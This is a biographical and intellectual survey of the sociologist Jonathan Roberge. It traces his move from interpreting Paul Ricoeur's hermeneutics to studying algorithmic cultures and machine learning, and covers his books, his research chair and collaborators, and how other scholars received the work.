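# Jonathan Roberge: from Ricoeur scholar to sociologist of artificial intelligence

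## Sociological training and the work on Paul Ricoeur, to 2011

Jonathan Roberge is a Quebec sociologist of digital culture, algorithms and artificial intelligence, and a professor at the Institut national de la recherche scientifique (INRS) in Montreal. He and Destiny Tchehouali of the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM) hold a Quebec research chair on AI and digital technologies in French (Madoyan, 2024, *Jonathan Roberge to Head Research Chair in French-language AI and Digital Technologies*). He came to these subjects from philosophy, as an interpreter of the French thinker Paul Ricoeur (1913–2005).

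Roberge began in hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, which first dealt with texts and which later thinkers extended to actions and institutions. Up to 2011 he published mainly in this field and in cultural sociology, which treats shared meanings as a force in social life rather than a by-product of economic interests. He turned to technical subjects afterwards. Science and technology studies (STS) examines how people make scientific knowledge and technologies, and how others come to accept them. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns an input into an output, such as the one a search engine uses to rank web pages. In machine learning, a computer program derives its behaviour from data instead of from hand-written rules.

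### Education and early posts

The earliest record found of Roberge's training is an essay, *Comment peut-on lire l'action?* (2003), which he signed from the Université de Montréal without giving a rank or degree. In 2011 he gave UQAM as his affiliation. A later contributor note, The Portobello Bookshop's *Jonathan Roberge*, lists a faculty fellowship at Yale University's Center for Cultural Sociology without dates. The short biography in Loughborough University's *Professor Jonathan Roberge* begins with his work at INRS. Neither it nor the INRS announcement of his current chair lists any degrees. No thesis record has been found, and the year of his doctorate, the university that awarded it and any postdoctoral posts remain undocumented. His 2008 book on Ricoeur may be a reworked thesis, but this is a guess based on its form.

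### Reading action like a text

In a 2015 encyclopedia entry, *Ricoeur, Paul (1913–2005)*, Roberge described Ricoeur as working where several schools of philosophy met and in constant exchange with the human sciences. That exchange was already the subject of the 2003 essay. Human action is hard for social scientists to understand because an act is over almost as soon as it happens, mixes with thousands of others, and has more than one meaning. Roberge set out to test Ricoeur's proposal, made in an article on "the model of the text", to approach action indirectly by studying it as one studies writing.

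The analogy between texts and actions rests on four comparisons. First, writing fixes what someone said, which would otherwise vanish. Actions also leave something fixed: the "yes" of a bride or groom has a content that other people can later identify as the same act, and some acts leave a mark on history. (Roberge regretted that Ricoeur had done so little with this notion of a mark, and developed it using the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's idea of the epoch-making event, which divides time into a before and an after.) Second, authors lose control of their texts, as people do of their acts. An act has consequences that nobody intended, it becomes so mixed with other people's acts that no one can say who is responsible, and institutions outlive their founders. Third, speakers refer to a situation they share, whereas a text opens a world to people who were never there. An important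 action likewise keeps a meaning beyond the conditions that produced it. Fourth, anyone who can read may read a text, and later generations may interpret an act with as much right as its contemporaries.

If action resembles a text in these ways, interpreting it calls for a method of reading. A reader guesses at the meaning of the whole, checks the guess against the parts and revises it. Ricoeur rejected the view, associated with Wilhelm Dilthey, that explanation belongs to the natural sciences and understanding to the human sciences. Roberge traces Ricoeur's argument through his response to Claude Lévi-Strauss, the anthropologist who broke myths into units and worked out, almost algebraically, how they combine and oppose one another. Ricoeur accepted this analysis as a stage of interpretation, but he saw no reason to study myths so closely unless they concerned something, such as death or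 sexuality. For Ricoeur, explanation has to lead back to understanding, which ends in what he called appropriation, where readers take up the world that a text proposes and come to understand themselves differently.

Roberge concluded that textuality is not reality and that reading gives nobody direct influence over social change. Knowledge, in his view, could only be the "vigilant companion" of change. He saw this limit as a merit because it guards against both dogmatists, whose knowledge is too "usable", and sceptics, who have no knowledge to use.

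### The book of 2008

Five years later he organized a book, *Paul Ricœur, la culture et les sciences humaines* (2008), around the same detour. It has ten chapters in three parts, in which Roberge considers understanding in relation to other people, then the work, then oneself.

Ricoeur's formula, the "Cogito mediated by the whole universe of signs", connects the parts. The Cogito is Descartes's "I think", the one certainty a thinker was supposed to have directly. On Roberge's reading, Ricoeur keeps the thinking self but denies that it can know itself directly by looking inward. People must come to know themselves through the words, stories, works and institutions in which human beings have left signs of their lives, which takes time and can go wrong.

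The first part opens with this criticism of Descartes and moves on to other people: acting together, dialogue, the struggle for recognition, and the symbols that hold a society together. The second part covers symbols and texts, then conflict, then renunciation, by which Roberge means giving up the hope of complete knowledge. The third part returns to the self, which now has a history. Its subjects are "ipseity" (being oneself, as distinct from staying the same), the identity people give themselves by telling their life stories, and "attestation", which Roberge develops from self-esteem to a life with and for others in just institutions.

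Roberge describes the middle part as an arc that rises to the point where a reader appropriates the world of a text, then descends towards society, starting with the chapter on conflict. He quotes Ricoeur, who cites Plato, as saying that the descent is harder and shows who the true philosopher is.

### Three kinds of conflict

That chapter, *La triple conflictualité* (2008), grew out of an article that Roberge had published while the book was in preparation, *Pluralité de l'agon* (2007). "Agon" is Greek for a contest. In a footnote to the article, Roberge sided with the historian François Dosse against the sociologist Luc Boltanski in a dispute over how much conflict matters in Ricoeur. Dosse rejected the common picture of a philosopher always in search of consensus, and the whole chapter depends on Roberge's agreement with him.

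He begins with the conflict of interpretations. Some parts of a text matter more than others to the whole, and readers differ over which. A reader therefore needs some check against confirming a guess just for the pleasure of it. The philosopher of science Karl Popper had tested claims by asking how they might turn out to be false. For Ricoeur, rival interpretations serve as that test, and a reading stands until somebody defends a better one.

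Ricoeur compares the process to a trial, an idea he takes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. One side brings a charge, the other tries to defeat it, and the first attacks the defence. The judge rules, and the loser may appeal. Appeals in court eventually run out, but only because the state enforces the final ruling. Nobody has that power in literary criticism or social science, and Ricoeur calls it violence to impose a last word there. Roberge points out that the opponents in such a trial treat each other as legitimate, since both submit to the court, and that neither wants to annihilate the other. An interpretation still has to be more probable than its rival, so the comparison does not make all readings equally good. Historians are in the same position when a witness may be lying, because their only remedy is to find a more credible one.

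Roberge then turns to social conflict. Words have several senses, so people misunderstand each other, and they disagree about what their own actions mean. Like Ricoeur, he rejects both "dialogue at any price", the fault of a certain self-satisfied Christian conscience, and "conflict at any price", for which his examples are Hitler and Pol Pot. Most conflicts are partial. People may side with one group in a sporting rivalry, another on a social question and a third in a political debate, and because these divisions cross, hostility does not build up along a single one. As alliances form and dissolve, a society comes to see its own shape.

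Many of the quarrels are about who gets what, and people judge who deserves what by different standards. Roberge again draws on Boltanski, this time with Laurent Thévenot, for the idea of regimes of justification, the competing standards of worth that people appeal to when they defend an action in public. A conductor faces different tests from a first violinist, and the tests for a banker differ even more. Within one regime, the parties can dispute whether someone has passed the test. When they appeal to different regimes, they have no common test, and each side wants to settle the matter by its own. A compromise then suspends the dispute without resolving it, and Roberge insists that this has nothing to do with consensus.

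The courtroom comparison fits this situation badly, because a court needs a judge whom both sides accept, and two regimes in collision have none. Roberge does not return to the comparison here, though he more or less concedes the difficulty by turning to compromise.

Roberge turns last to political conflict. Following Ricoeur's *Oneself as Another*, he defines democracy as a regime in which conflicts are open and people can negotiate them under known rules. Neither science nor dogma can determine the public good, so a plurality of opinions is not a sign of illness. His example is same-sex marriage in Canada, which became a political issue only through long public work and without general agreement. Such politics has a horizontal side, people acting in concert, which Hannah Arendt called power. It also has a vertical side, which Ricoeur describes with Max Weber's vocabulary of command, obedience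 and the state's monopoly of force. A political society needs both sides, but they conflict, which Ricoeur calls the "political paradox".

The scheme's materials come from Ricoeur, but the chain of three conflicts, each leading into the next, seems to be in good part Roberge's own. Roberge is fairly open about this. He admits that the ethics of dissent he finds in Ricoeur is sometimes only implicit. In a footnote he concedes that a phrase about the "conflictual" structure of the social imagination referred more particularly to ideology and utopia, and he defends reading it more widely. He also notes that Ricoeur did not pursue the idea of democracy as a regime without fixed foundations, and seemed content to leave it to others, among them the political philosopher Claude Lefort.

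### Ricoeur's method turned on Ricoeur

The sociologist Michel Messu (2010), in *Essai bibliographique/Review Essay*, reviewed the book together with Dosse's 712-page intellectual biography of Ricoeur and found the two approaches antithetical. Dosse follows Ricoeur's life, while Roberge, in Messu's account, applies Ricoeur's own hermeneutics to his writings, including minor texts, and reconstructs his thought from them with little regard for the man. Ricoeur himself provides the justification, since he held that a reader has to understand the matter of a text first, and only then the person behind it. The book's layout supports Messu's reading, as the section Roberge calls "Biographie" comes after the conclusion and fills four pages at most.

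Messu praised the book as a truly architectonic piece of work. His one reservation was more about the disciplines than about Roberge. He thought Roberge presented philosophy as conciliatory toward the social sciences, but that social scientists had not yet reconciled themselves to philosophy.

Because Roberge sets biography aside, his main text presents the political paradox as a problem of pure theory, a drawback Messu does not mention. Ricoeur recalled that the uprising in Budapest, which Soviet tanks put down, prompted his article on the paradox, and that the article shaped everything he later wrote on politics. Roberge quotes this recollection only in a footnote.

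### Towards a critical hermeneutics

After the book, Roberge wrote *Jeffrey C. Alexander et les dix ans du programme fort en sociologie culturelle* (2009), an article on the "strong program" of the sociologist Jeffrey Alexander, who holds that meanings shape social life in their own right. The subject was close to Roberge's work on Ricoeur. In a note to the 2003 essay, Roberge had already pointed out the similarity between Ricoeur's "symbolic network" of culture and the "webs of significance" of the anthropologist Clifford Geertz.

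In 2011 he published the article "What is critical hermeneutics?" in English. Critical hermeneutics is his name for an approach that combines interpreting meaning with criticizing power and ideology. He argues that it has to link a theory of meaning to a theory of action and experience. The earlier writings help to show why. With only a theory of meaning, one can explain how a myth or an institution makes sense, as Lévi-Strauss could, but not what people do with it or how they live under it. Action is hard to grasp until it has left a meaning that others can read. Experience is part of appropriation, in which an interpretation changes the person who makes it.

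The word "critical" refers to two requirements, which Roberge had already distinguished in the chapter on conflict. The first, from Kant, is that interpreters examine the limits of their own knowledge and the conditions that make it possible. The second, from critical theory and above all from Jürgen Habermas, is that they examine the uses and abuses of power. Habermas had attacked Gadamer for rehabilitating prejudice, authority and tradition, which Habermas saw as sources of domination. Ricoeur considered the quarrel secondary. He thought that Gadamer had never asked anyone to submit blindly to tradition, and that the useful task was to make the two positions work together.

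Ideology is the clearest example of what the second demand adds. For Ricoeur, it gives a group a lasting image of itself, justifies those who rule, and distorts or hides what they do. Rulers claim more legitimacy than the governed would spontaneously grant them, and ideology makes up the difference. An interpreter who stopped at the first function would only describe the group's image of itself, while a critic also asks who benefits from it. But the critic cannot simply reject the image, because it also helps hold the group together.

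Roberge himself says that a political society has no Archimedean point, and that its members, critics included, can see it only from within, through its conflicts. A criticism of ideology is therefore one interpretation among rivals, and the critic has to show that it is better than the others. In the 2008 chapter Roberge is certain that criteria for this exist, which Ricoeur calls "criteria of relative superiority", but he does not say what they are.

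## INRS, the Canada Research Chair and the study of algorithms, 2012 to 2017

Roberge took up digital culture at INRS, a Quebec university institution that does only research and graduate teaching. It dates from 1969 and had more than 1,400 students, professors and staff in 2020, according to INRS's *Une importante subvention de recherche en sociologie de l'intelligence artificielle* (2020). At the time, three of its four centres worked on the environment, on energy and telecommunications, and on health. Roberge belongs to the fourth, Urbanisation Culture Société, which has premises in Montreal and Quebec City.

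The date of his appointment at INRS is undocumented. Loughborough University dates his research chair to 2012, and such a chair requires a host university, so he had probably arrived by then. He was certainly there by July 2013, when he signed a report for INRS. In September 2016 he was still an assistant professor, according to Universität Konstanz's *New release* (2016), and Loughborough lists him as a full professor by about 2021–22. No record of the promotions in between has been found. Université Laval called him "professeur associé" in October 2016, but in Quebec that is an adjunct's title and does not indicate his rank at INRS. The Konstanz notice also mentions the fellowship at Yale's Center for Cultural Sociology, so he held it alongside his INRS post in 2016, but its start and end dates are unknown.

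The Canada Research Chairs are a federal program that pays universities to attract and keep researchers. Roberge's chair is officially the Canada Research Chair in New Digital Environments and Cultural Intermediation, a translation of the French title in the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions*. The Loughborough and Konstanz biographies use a shorter name for the same post, "Digital Culture". Roberge was already using the long title in 2013, so it was not introduced with a later renewal.

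His chair is in Tier 2, the level for emerging researchers. A Tier 2 chair lasts five years, can be renewed once, and brings the university $100,000 a year, according to Geothermal Canada's *Using Subsurface Energy to Power the Future of Remote Communities*, which discusses another INRS chair. The federal record shows a grant of $500,000 over five years from 1 December 2017. If the first term began in 2012, this grant was the one permitted renewal. Counting five years from its start, it would have ended at the end of November 2022, but no notice of the chair's closing has been found. Roberge still held the chair in December 2020, according to INRS's *A major research grant awarded to Professor Roberge's team* (2020).

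### The Nenic Lab

The chair's laboratory, INRS's *Laboratory on New Digital Environments and Cultural Intermediation*, was called the Nenic Lab, after the initials of the chair's French title. Its purpose was to study how new technologies affect the making, use and public funding of culture, and to advise organizations and policy makers dealing with the changes. Its equipment was modest: camcorders, portable computers, and a server for NVivo, a program for sorting and labelling interviews and documents. The equipment had to be portable because the researchers travelled between Montreal and Quebec City. The Canada Foundation for Innovation paid for it, and anyone at the Urbanisation Culture Société centre could use it. INRS credits the lab with research that went into the digital policy of Quebec's arts council.

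There is no staff list, so the best evidence of who worked there, and on what, is the report *Enjeux et acteurs autour de la création d'un Média Lab* (Roberge, 2013). It lists three collaborators: Gabrielle Doucet-Simard, Jean-Daniel Glazer-Allard and Louis Melançon. Melançon took a master's degree at INRS and later wrote the Google Glass study with Roberge.

A committee promoting digital arts and interactive entertainment had asked the lab whether Quebec City could have a media lab like the one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team compared that model with two Canadian ones, Hexagram in Montreal and the Banff Centre in Alberta, and interviewed 14 people from the region's technology, research and arts organizations. Many of them did not know about the project or did not understand it. Roberge thought this was partly excusable because nobody had a clear definition of a media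 lab. He thought it normal that the term had several meanings and left the local participants to agree on a working definition. The team also studied three existing partnerships, including one between the games company Ubisoft and a Université Laval laboratory, and found that personal relationships mattered more than expected.

Roberge accepted several meanings, as he had in his work on Ricoeur, but offered little criticism of power. The clients wanted economic development, and he took that aim as given.

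### From critics to platforms

"Cultural intermediation", the second half of the chair's title, is the work of selecting, ranking and presenting culture to the public. A newspaper critic who decides which of the week's films to review is an intermediary, and so is a website that lists some films ahead of others.

In *Critique and the deliberate professional*, a chapter for a book on professional education, Roberge (2016) considered what happens to the older intermediaries when audiences can take part online. He was fairly hopeful, arguing that established intellectuals and critics were redefining good taste and cultural legitimacy, and so building a more horizontal and "somewhat democratic" public sphere. But he warned against blind faith in digital technology, because social media platforms also organize what circulates, usually in ways that outsiders cannot inspect or hold to account, and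 users come to regard the result as normal. Professionals therefore had to criticize the infrastructure as well as the works that pass through it.

In 2017, Roberge published an essay with Guillaume Grenon on the internet in Quebec. Its subtitle, as given in LabCMO's *Publications Jonathan Roberge*, refers to new modes of digital regulation of culture. Platforms as well as governments can regulate culture in this sense. A platform that ranks songs or films affects what people are likely to find, so a sociologist of culture needs to know something about algorithms.

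He made the connection most fully with the German sociologist Robert Seyfert. In *Was sind Algorithmuskulturen?*, they call algorithms the central gatekeepers of the present, successors to patrons of the arts and newspaper critics. One of their examples is the $1 million prize that Netflix offered in 2006 to anyone who could make its recommendations 10% more accurate. They cite Blake Hallinan and Ted Striphas, who saw the contest as a sign that engineers were now settling questions of cultural authority. Better recommendations also have commercial value, because satisfied customers supply more data, which the company can use to improve its recommendations further. Music services still offer playlists compiled by people, however, and the two kinds of gatekeeping exist side by side, sometimes in tension.

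### Why "cultures" and not "culture"

Seyfert was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Konstanz, where he and Roberge organized a three-day conference called "Algorithmic Cultures" in June 2014. Both editors gave talks, according to a report by H-Soz-Kult, a German academic news service. Seyfert spoke on automated financial trading. He found that traders had to watch their algorithms so constantly that they became deeply attached to them, even though automation might be expected to remove emotion from the market.

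Roberge's talk was about how search engines handle ambiguous words. One word can have several meanings and several words can share one, so companies use machine learning to infer which meaning a user intends. He argued that each attempt makes the web more complex and so creates new ambiguity, which companies then promise to resolve. Much of the chapter on conflict in his 2008 book was based on the same fact about language, but there people had to resolve their misunderstandings themselves.

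The conference led to a book, *Algorithmic Cultures*, which Seyfert and Roberge edited and Routledge published in 2016. The publisher transcript released a German edition, *Algorithmuskulturen*, in 2017. In the opening chapter, the two editors explain why the title uses the plural.

The media theorist Alexander Galloway had already described contemporary culture as algorithmic, and Striphas had tried to define what that meant. Roberge and Seyfert admire both but think Striphas's account is too general because it still assumes a single culture. To correct this, they draw on the French historian Michel de Certeau, who insisted in the 1970s that one can define culture only in the plural. They compare culture to an archipelago like the Bahamas, which is many islands and also one place.

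Google is one of the islands. Its staff try to anticipate what users want, users learn what kind of query works, and website owners try to exploit the ranking, so Google responds with a new version. Over time these loops produce habits and standards peculiar to Google. Roberge and Seyfert call this independence "relative autonomy", a term Jeffrey Alexander uses for culture. The autonomy is only relative because techniques spread from one field to another. Financial firms borrowed theorems of probability from gambling, and chess programs influenced research on artificial intelligence for years.

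Roberge and Seyfert also use the plural to guard against the idea that power now simply resides in algorithms. They quote sociologists who had written almost that, and object that it makes algorithms look all-powerful when they are often messy and ambiguous. They make a similar point about the "black box", the usual image for a system whose workings outsiders cannot see, arguing that there are many black boxes, each opaque for its own reasons.

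### What algorithms do

Roberge and Seyfert's main claim is that algorithms are performative, a term from the philosophy of language. When a bride says "yes" at her wedding, she helps bring about a marriage rather than describing one. Similarly, an algorithm is performative if using it changes what it is supposed to measure or sort. Roberge and Seyfert borrow the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's phrase "an engine, not a camera" to describe such a device.

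Their clearest case is plagiarism detection, which they take from Lucas Introna, a contributor to the book. The software looks for strings of words that match other texts. Writers learn this and change their wording until the matches disappear. The software therefore separates skilful copiers from clumsy ones, and the skilful ones count as original authors. A trade in made-to-order essays has developed around it. The software was meant to enforce an existing idea of originality, but its use has changed what originality means in practice.

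Roberge and Seyfert say that algorithms are meaningful because they are performative, and vice versa. Tarleton Gillespie's chapter on "trending" lists, such as those on Twitter, illustrates this. Nobody outside the company knows exactly what such a list measures, but users treat it as a picture of what "we" care about and complain when a subject they think important is missing.

Roberge and Seyfert treat algorithms as routines, like those of people, and follow the philosopher Gilles Deleuze in holding that no repetition is quite identical to the last. Computer scientists usually define an algorithm as an exact procedure that a machine carries out the same way every time, so if something goes wrong, a person has made a mistake in the design or the use. Roberge and Seyfert reject this as a description of algorithms in use, and write that computer science excludes deviation by definition.

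They support this with examples of failures. In 2010, the price of an important American stock-market future fell 5% in five minutes and recovered within the next ten. High-frequency traders had been passing contracts rapidly back and forth, trading more than 27,000 for a net gain of about 200 contracts. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $400 million in 45 minutes when an algorithm malfunctioned. The most instructive case, from Shintaro Miyazaki's chapter, is the breakdown of AT&T's telephone network in 1990. After a software update, each part of the network could recover from a fault by itself, but its recovery set off a reaction that knocked out its neighbours, and the network could not get out of the cycle without human help.

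These cases support a narrower conclusion than the one Roberge and Seyfert draw. The parts of the AT&T network followed their instructions, including those for recovery, and the network collapsed as a result. So someone can know every instruction and still not know what a large system will do, which is a good reason to study algorithms where people use them. But this does not show that a program varies from one run to the next as a person's habits do. The recovery routines also count against the charge about computer science, since engineers would not have written them if they had ruled out failure.

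According to H-Soz-Kult, Gillespie had warned more broadly in his closing lecture at Konstanz that scholars credit algorithms with too much explanatory power and with meanings their programmers never intended. Speakers had apparently made the same criticism throughout the conference. Roberge and Seyfert partly answer this criticism by refusing to treat algorithms as rulers. But they also compare a network stuck in such a loop to Bartleby, Herman Melville's clerk who "would prefer not to" do his work, which is the sort of language Gillespie was warning about.

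### The case of Google Glass

Google Glass was a computer worn like a pair of spectacles, with a small display and a camera. Melançon spoke about it at Konstanz, and one slide from the talk, *Project Glass* (Melançon, 2014), quotes a writer who mocks engineers for thinking they could make glasses cool by wearing them. The talk grew into an article, *Being the King Kong of algorithmic culture is a tough job* (Roberge and Melançon, 2017), which followed the public debate for 18 months after Google announced the device.

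They analysed it with Boltanski and Thévenot's regimes of justification, the competing standards of worth that Roberge had used in 2008 to explain social conflict. They found that Google defended itself with four of them: techno-scientific, economic, political and moral-aesthetic. Roughly, the standards are whether a thing is a technical advance, worth the money, good for the public, and decent and attractive. The four worked as a network, so when one kind of argument failed to persuade people, Google could adapt another.

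Engineers can replace a weak battery, but a better one will not help if people feel that it is rude to wear a camera at dinner. Google seems to have understood this. Roberge and Seyfert, who use Glass as an example in their introduction, report that the company hired a Swedish designer to work on the colours and the minimal frame. This appeal to the moral-aesthetic standard failed by that same standard, as reviewers found the device ugly and embarrassing and its wearers became known as "glassholes". Astro Teller, the head of Google's research division X, later regretted the fashion campaign for another reason, saying that it had "sent signals that it was a finished product" (quoted in Noble and Roberts, 2020, *Through Google-Colored Glass(es)*).

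Roberge and Melançon regard the criticism of Google Glass as performative too, and later events support this view. Roberge and Seyfert count hostile judgments of taste and manners among the main reasons Google withdrew Glass. The algorithmic product needed a public willing to be seen with it, and critics helped put people off.

Their forecast that the meanings of Glass would remain "profoundly ambiguous for some time to come" has held up less well. *Augmenting justice* (2017), another study of the press coverage, found the response to Glass overwhelmingly negative. But it also found a positive response to police body cameras, which fits the idea of regimes rather well. Although both devices are wearable cameras, the public apparently judged Glass as a matter of manners and privilege and body cameras as a means of holding the police to account.

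Roberge and Melançon also changed the theory when they applied it. For Boltanski and Thévenot, everyone in a dispute shares the regimes, which is why people can appeal to them. Roberge and Melançon write of "Google's regimes", as if a company could have its own. If it can, it becomes harder to tell a standard that binds Google from a theme in its publicity.

### Ricoeur after 2012

Roberge continued to write about hermeneutics during these years. He published an encyclopedia entry on Ricoeur in 2015 and a ten-page chapter, "Hermeneutics and Cultural Sociology", in a Sage handbook in 2016. Université Laval's *Nouvelles parutions* (2016) announced that chapter and *Algorithmic Cultures* on the same day. By themselves, the two texts are weak evidence that he was still doing research on hermeneutics, because editors ask established specialists for such surveys long after the specialists have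 turned to other subjects.

The vocabulary is better evidence that Roberge kept his method and changed what he applied it to. In the entry, he stressed that for Ricoeur the meaning of an action is never settled and people must constantly negotiate it. Roberge and Seyfert describe algorithms in nearly the same terms, as objects under continual negotiation, although they take the word from the geographer Rob Kitchin. They also say that algorithms are textual before they are mathematical and, like texts, make sense only in context. They see the Glass affair as a conflict of interpretations.

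Ricoeur's idea of appropriation, in which reading changes the reader, is harder to apply to algorithms. Writers who reword their essays for a plagiarism detector change their behaviour without having read its algorithm, which its owner may keep secret.

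## Michael Castelle and the turn to machine learning, 2018 to 2021

On 10 October 2018, Roberge hosted a workshop at INRS in Montreal called "The Cultural Life of Machine Learning", ahead of that year's conference of the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR). He organized it with Michael Castelle of the University of Warwick and Thomas Crosbie of the Royal Danish Defence College. The workshop was about machine learning, whereas *Algorithmic Cultures* had dealt with algorithms of every kind. It focused especially on deep learning, which passes data through many layers of simple calculations and adjusts those calculations until the results improve. Roberge signed the call for papers as "professeur-chercheur agrégé", an associate professor, so he was promoted from assistant professor between September 2016 and mid-2018.

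The organizers wrote in the call, AoIR's *CfP* (2018), that AI was "very much in full hype mode". Its advocates spoke of a "tsunami" or a "revolution", and the organizers thought such talk might be self-fulfilling. A government that expects a revolution is likely to fund it, and students choose their subjects accordingly. So the organizers could call the talk hype without claiming that it would prove false.

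They asked how scholars could build a field of "critical AI studies" that was both detailed and broad, and proposed starting with knowledge, agency and power. The only histories of machine learning came from insiders, who described how neural networks rose in the 1950s, fell a decade later and returned after 2006. The organizers wanted researchers to study the laboratories themselves. They also asked what it means for a program to act when it infers and predicts instead of following fixed rules. One example was Amazon's Echo speaker, which turns a user's wish into a purchase.

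The organizers discussed power using Michel Foucault's term "governmentality", which here refers to who organizes a field, for what purposes and by what means. Companies such as Google and Facebook gave away their algorithms but kept the data that made the algorithms useful. Finally, the organizers asked whether ethics could "stand alone" without a developed criticism of AI. Roberge was already studying a case of this in Montreal.

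### What Castelle brought

Castelle finished his doctoral thesis in sociology at the University of Chicago in 2017, on the databases and messaging software behind online marketplaces. He also has a computer science degree from Brown University and has worked as a software developer on projects ranging from 3D animation to online role-playing games. At Chicago he taught programming to graduate students. According to his Warwick profile, he published two essays on deep learning in September 2018, a month before the workshop. One of them, "Social Theory for Generative Networks (and Vice Versa)", was about networks that produce new material, such as images.

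Castelle could therefore discuss how the models work, which Roberge had mostly left to others. Roberge brought hermeneutics, the study of public justification and several years of work on algorithms as culture. The two edited a book with the same title and subtitle as the workshop, *The Cultural Life of Machine Learning*, and describe it as a baseline for future research (Roberge and Castelle, 2021). It came out at the end of November 2020, according to the publisher's page. Its nine chapters range from the pattern recognition research of the 1950s to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind laboratory.

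### An end-to-end sociology

In the opening chapter, Roberge and Castelle call for an "end-to-end sociology" of machine learning. Engineers use "end-to-end" for a system that learns the whole path from raw input to final output, without separately designed stages. Roberge and Castelle similarly want sociologists to follow machine learning from its historical origins through technical innovation to its political effects, and then back again, because those effects influence what researchers build next.

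Roberge and Castelle direct the proposal against research that begins "downstream", with a harm such as a biased decision, and looks upstream for its cause in the data or the code. They object that this takes the system's existence for granted. If the harm comes from a technical defect, the remedy will be technical too, and nobody has to ask why people built the system or whose purposes it serves. They consider this approach largely positivist, even if the researchers do not realize it, in that it treats a social matter as a set of facts to measure and correct.

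IBM, for example, offered a library of images for training facial recognition systems, hoping that greater accuracy would reduce bias. Roberge, Morin and Senneville observe in *Deep Learning's Governmentality* that groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union hold that better facial recognition is still bad for minorities who face discrimination. A more accurate system may help the police find them more reliably.

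Starting downstream does not always lead to such a narrow answer, and the objection works better against research that stops at the defect. Roberge and Castelle themselves cite Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, whose 2018 study of errors in commercial face analysis also showed how unrepresentative the standard collections of faces were. People whom a biased system has refused a job or a loan also need someone to correct it now, whatever its history.

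### Meaning, and the limits of interpretation

Roberge and Castelle trace how people came to claim that machine learning captures meaning. Earlier AI researchers had tried to write down what words mean as explicit rules. The alternative goes back to the linguist J. R. Firth, who said in 1957 that you know a word "by the company it keeps". A program can apply this idea by giving each word a list of numbers and adjusting them until words that appear in similar contexts have similar numbers. Roberge and Castelle cite the 2013 work of Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, which did this with very large collections of text. This method makes it tempting to say that the numbers contain the meaning.

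Christopher Manning, the computer scientist whose "tsunami" the workshop's organizers had quoted, later made this claim outright. His example was the word "shehnai". Someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai, but learns that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, knows something of what the word means. Manning concluded that language models learn meanings too, because they learn how words are connected.

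Roberge and Castelle regard machine learning's forms of interpretation as limited. A distinction by the linguist John Lyons, whom they cite, helps explain why. "Co-text" is the text around a word, while "context" also includes the situation in which someone uses it. The philosopher Christoph Durt adopts the same distinction in an article on language models, *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*. The sentence "This is a very insightful paper" may be praise or sarcasm, and a listener who knows the speaker can usually tell which. A model trained on text can use only the surrounding words. In reply to Manning, Durt argues that people learn from a dictionary because they already live among the things its words refer to.

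This is close to Ricoeur's answer to Lévi-Strauss, which Roberge had followed in his 2003 essay. Representing words as lists of numbers resembles Lévi-Strauss's analysis of myths, but on a vast scale. The lists record how words relate to each other and leave out what people use the words to talk about.

A machine-learning model changes as it processes texts, but only by adjusting numbers to make better predictions, which is not what Ricoeur meant by appropriation. Roberge and Castelle cite Gadamer, Habermas and Roberge's own 2011 article on critical hermeneutics. They also follow that article's programme in aiming to expose the limits of machine interpretation in order to change the technology's course.

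Some of what the two editors wrote about the models is out of date. In the 2018 call, they and Crosbie called deep learning's applications "as-yet unproven" and said its models produced a flow of "decontextualized classifications". The book appeared about six months after OpenAI introduced GPT-3 and two years before ChatGPT. Models now hold conversations, write software and carry out long tasks from instructions in ordinary language, so calling them "limited" can no longer mean that they handle language badly.

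Durt's argument allows for this. He argues that calculations on co-text make up for missing context "remarkably well", because the patterns come from people using language in real situations. He still denies that the models understand. If he is right, the philosophical claim still holds, but critics can no longer support it by pointing to clumsy output.

Roberge's next work on the subject, written with Tom Lebrun, was about Google's language models, and its argument did not depend on clumsy output. It appeared in *KI-Realitäten*, whose editors, Groß and Jordan (2023), summarize it. Roberge and Lebrun still discuss interpretation, but they reach an economic conclusion, that companies like Google have little incentive to select training data carefully and a strong one to enlarge their models and increase sales, and so amplify discriminatory effects that nobody intended.

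### How other scholars used the book

In *Critical AI*, the introduction to a special issue of the journal *American Literature*, the literary scholars Rita Raley and Jennifer Rhee (2023) survey the field that the workshop had tried to start. They take the book's title and contents as evidence that "AI" and "machine learning" have different associations, and even different scholarly communities, though these inform each other. "AI" is the usual word in headlines and advertising, while scholars who write about "machine learning" tend to go into technical detail. Raley and Rhee present the book as a study of the model itself, which Roberge and Castelle describe as a "relatively inert" structure of matrices and vectors that is entangled with social life.

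They also argue that critical AI has to think from inside the techniques, and that the critic should acquire some working skill with them. Their model is the artist Anna Ridler, who photographed thousands of tulips over three months, labelled each picture by hand and used them to train a network that generates images of flowers. Unlike most users of large commercial collections, Ridler knows where every item in her data came from. Castelle's background meets this standard better than Roberge's does. Most of Roberge's evidence about AI comes from interviews, newspapers and public statements, which show more about how people promote a technology than about how it works.

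Raley and Rhee end by calling for scholars to connect the interpretation of machine-learning models with hermeneutics "as it has been historically understood". Roberge had been doing more or less this, but they cite other scholars on that point. They seem to have valued the book mainly for its attention to models.

### Translating AI for the public

While the book was in preparation, Roberge published an article with Marius Senneville and Kevin Morin on how people explain AI to the public. Senneville was one of Roberge's master's students, and his thesis, *Reconfiguration des liens de collaboration entre acteurs industriels et universitaires* (Senneville-Robert, 2021), was about the ties between industrial and university AI researchers in Montreal and Toronto.

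The article relies on the French sociologist Michel Callon's concept of translation, by which an actor restates other people's interests to enlist them in a project. Callon developed it in a 1986 study of scallop fishing in Brittany. Three researchers wanted to know whether young scallops would attach themselves to underwater collectors, as they did in Japan. They told the fishermen that the experiment would protect their livelihood, and told fellow scientists that it would fill a gap in knowledge. Each group's goal now seemed to require the experiment, and a few representatives spoke for each group. The translation broke down when fishermen dredged up the protected scallops.

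Roberge, Senneville and Morin (2020) argue in *How to translate artificial intelligence* that excitement and fear about AI remain latent until someone puts them into specific language. Whoever does so becomes a "discursive entrepreneur" and can turn a justification into a claim that others accept as legitimate. Roberge had already used regimes of justification to study how the company behind Google Glass defended it. The concept of translation extends that analysis to whom a justification recruits. Roberge and his co-authors also call the process cybernetic, after the science of systems that correct themselves through feedback, because promoters of AI adjust their case in response to criticism.

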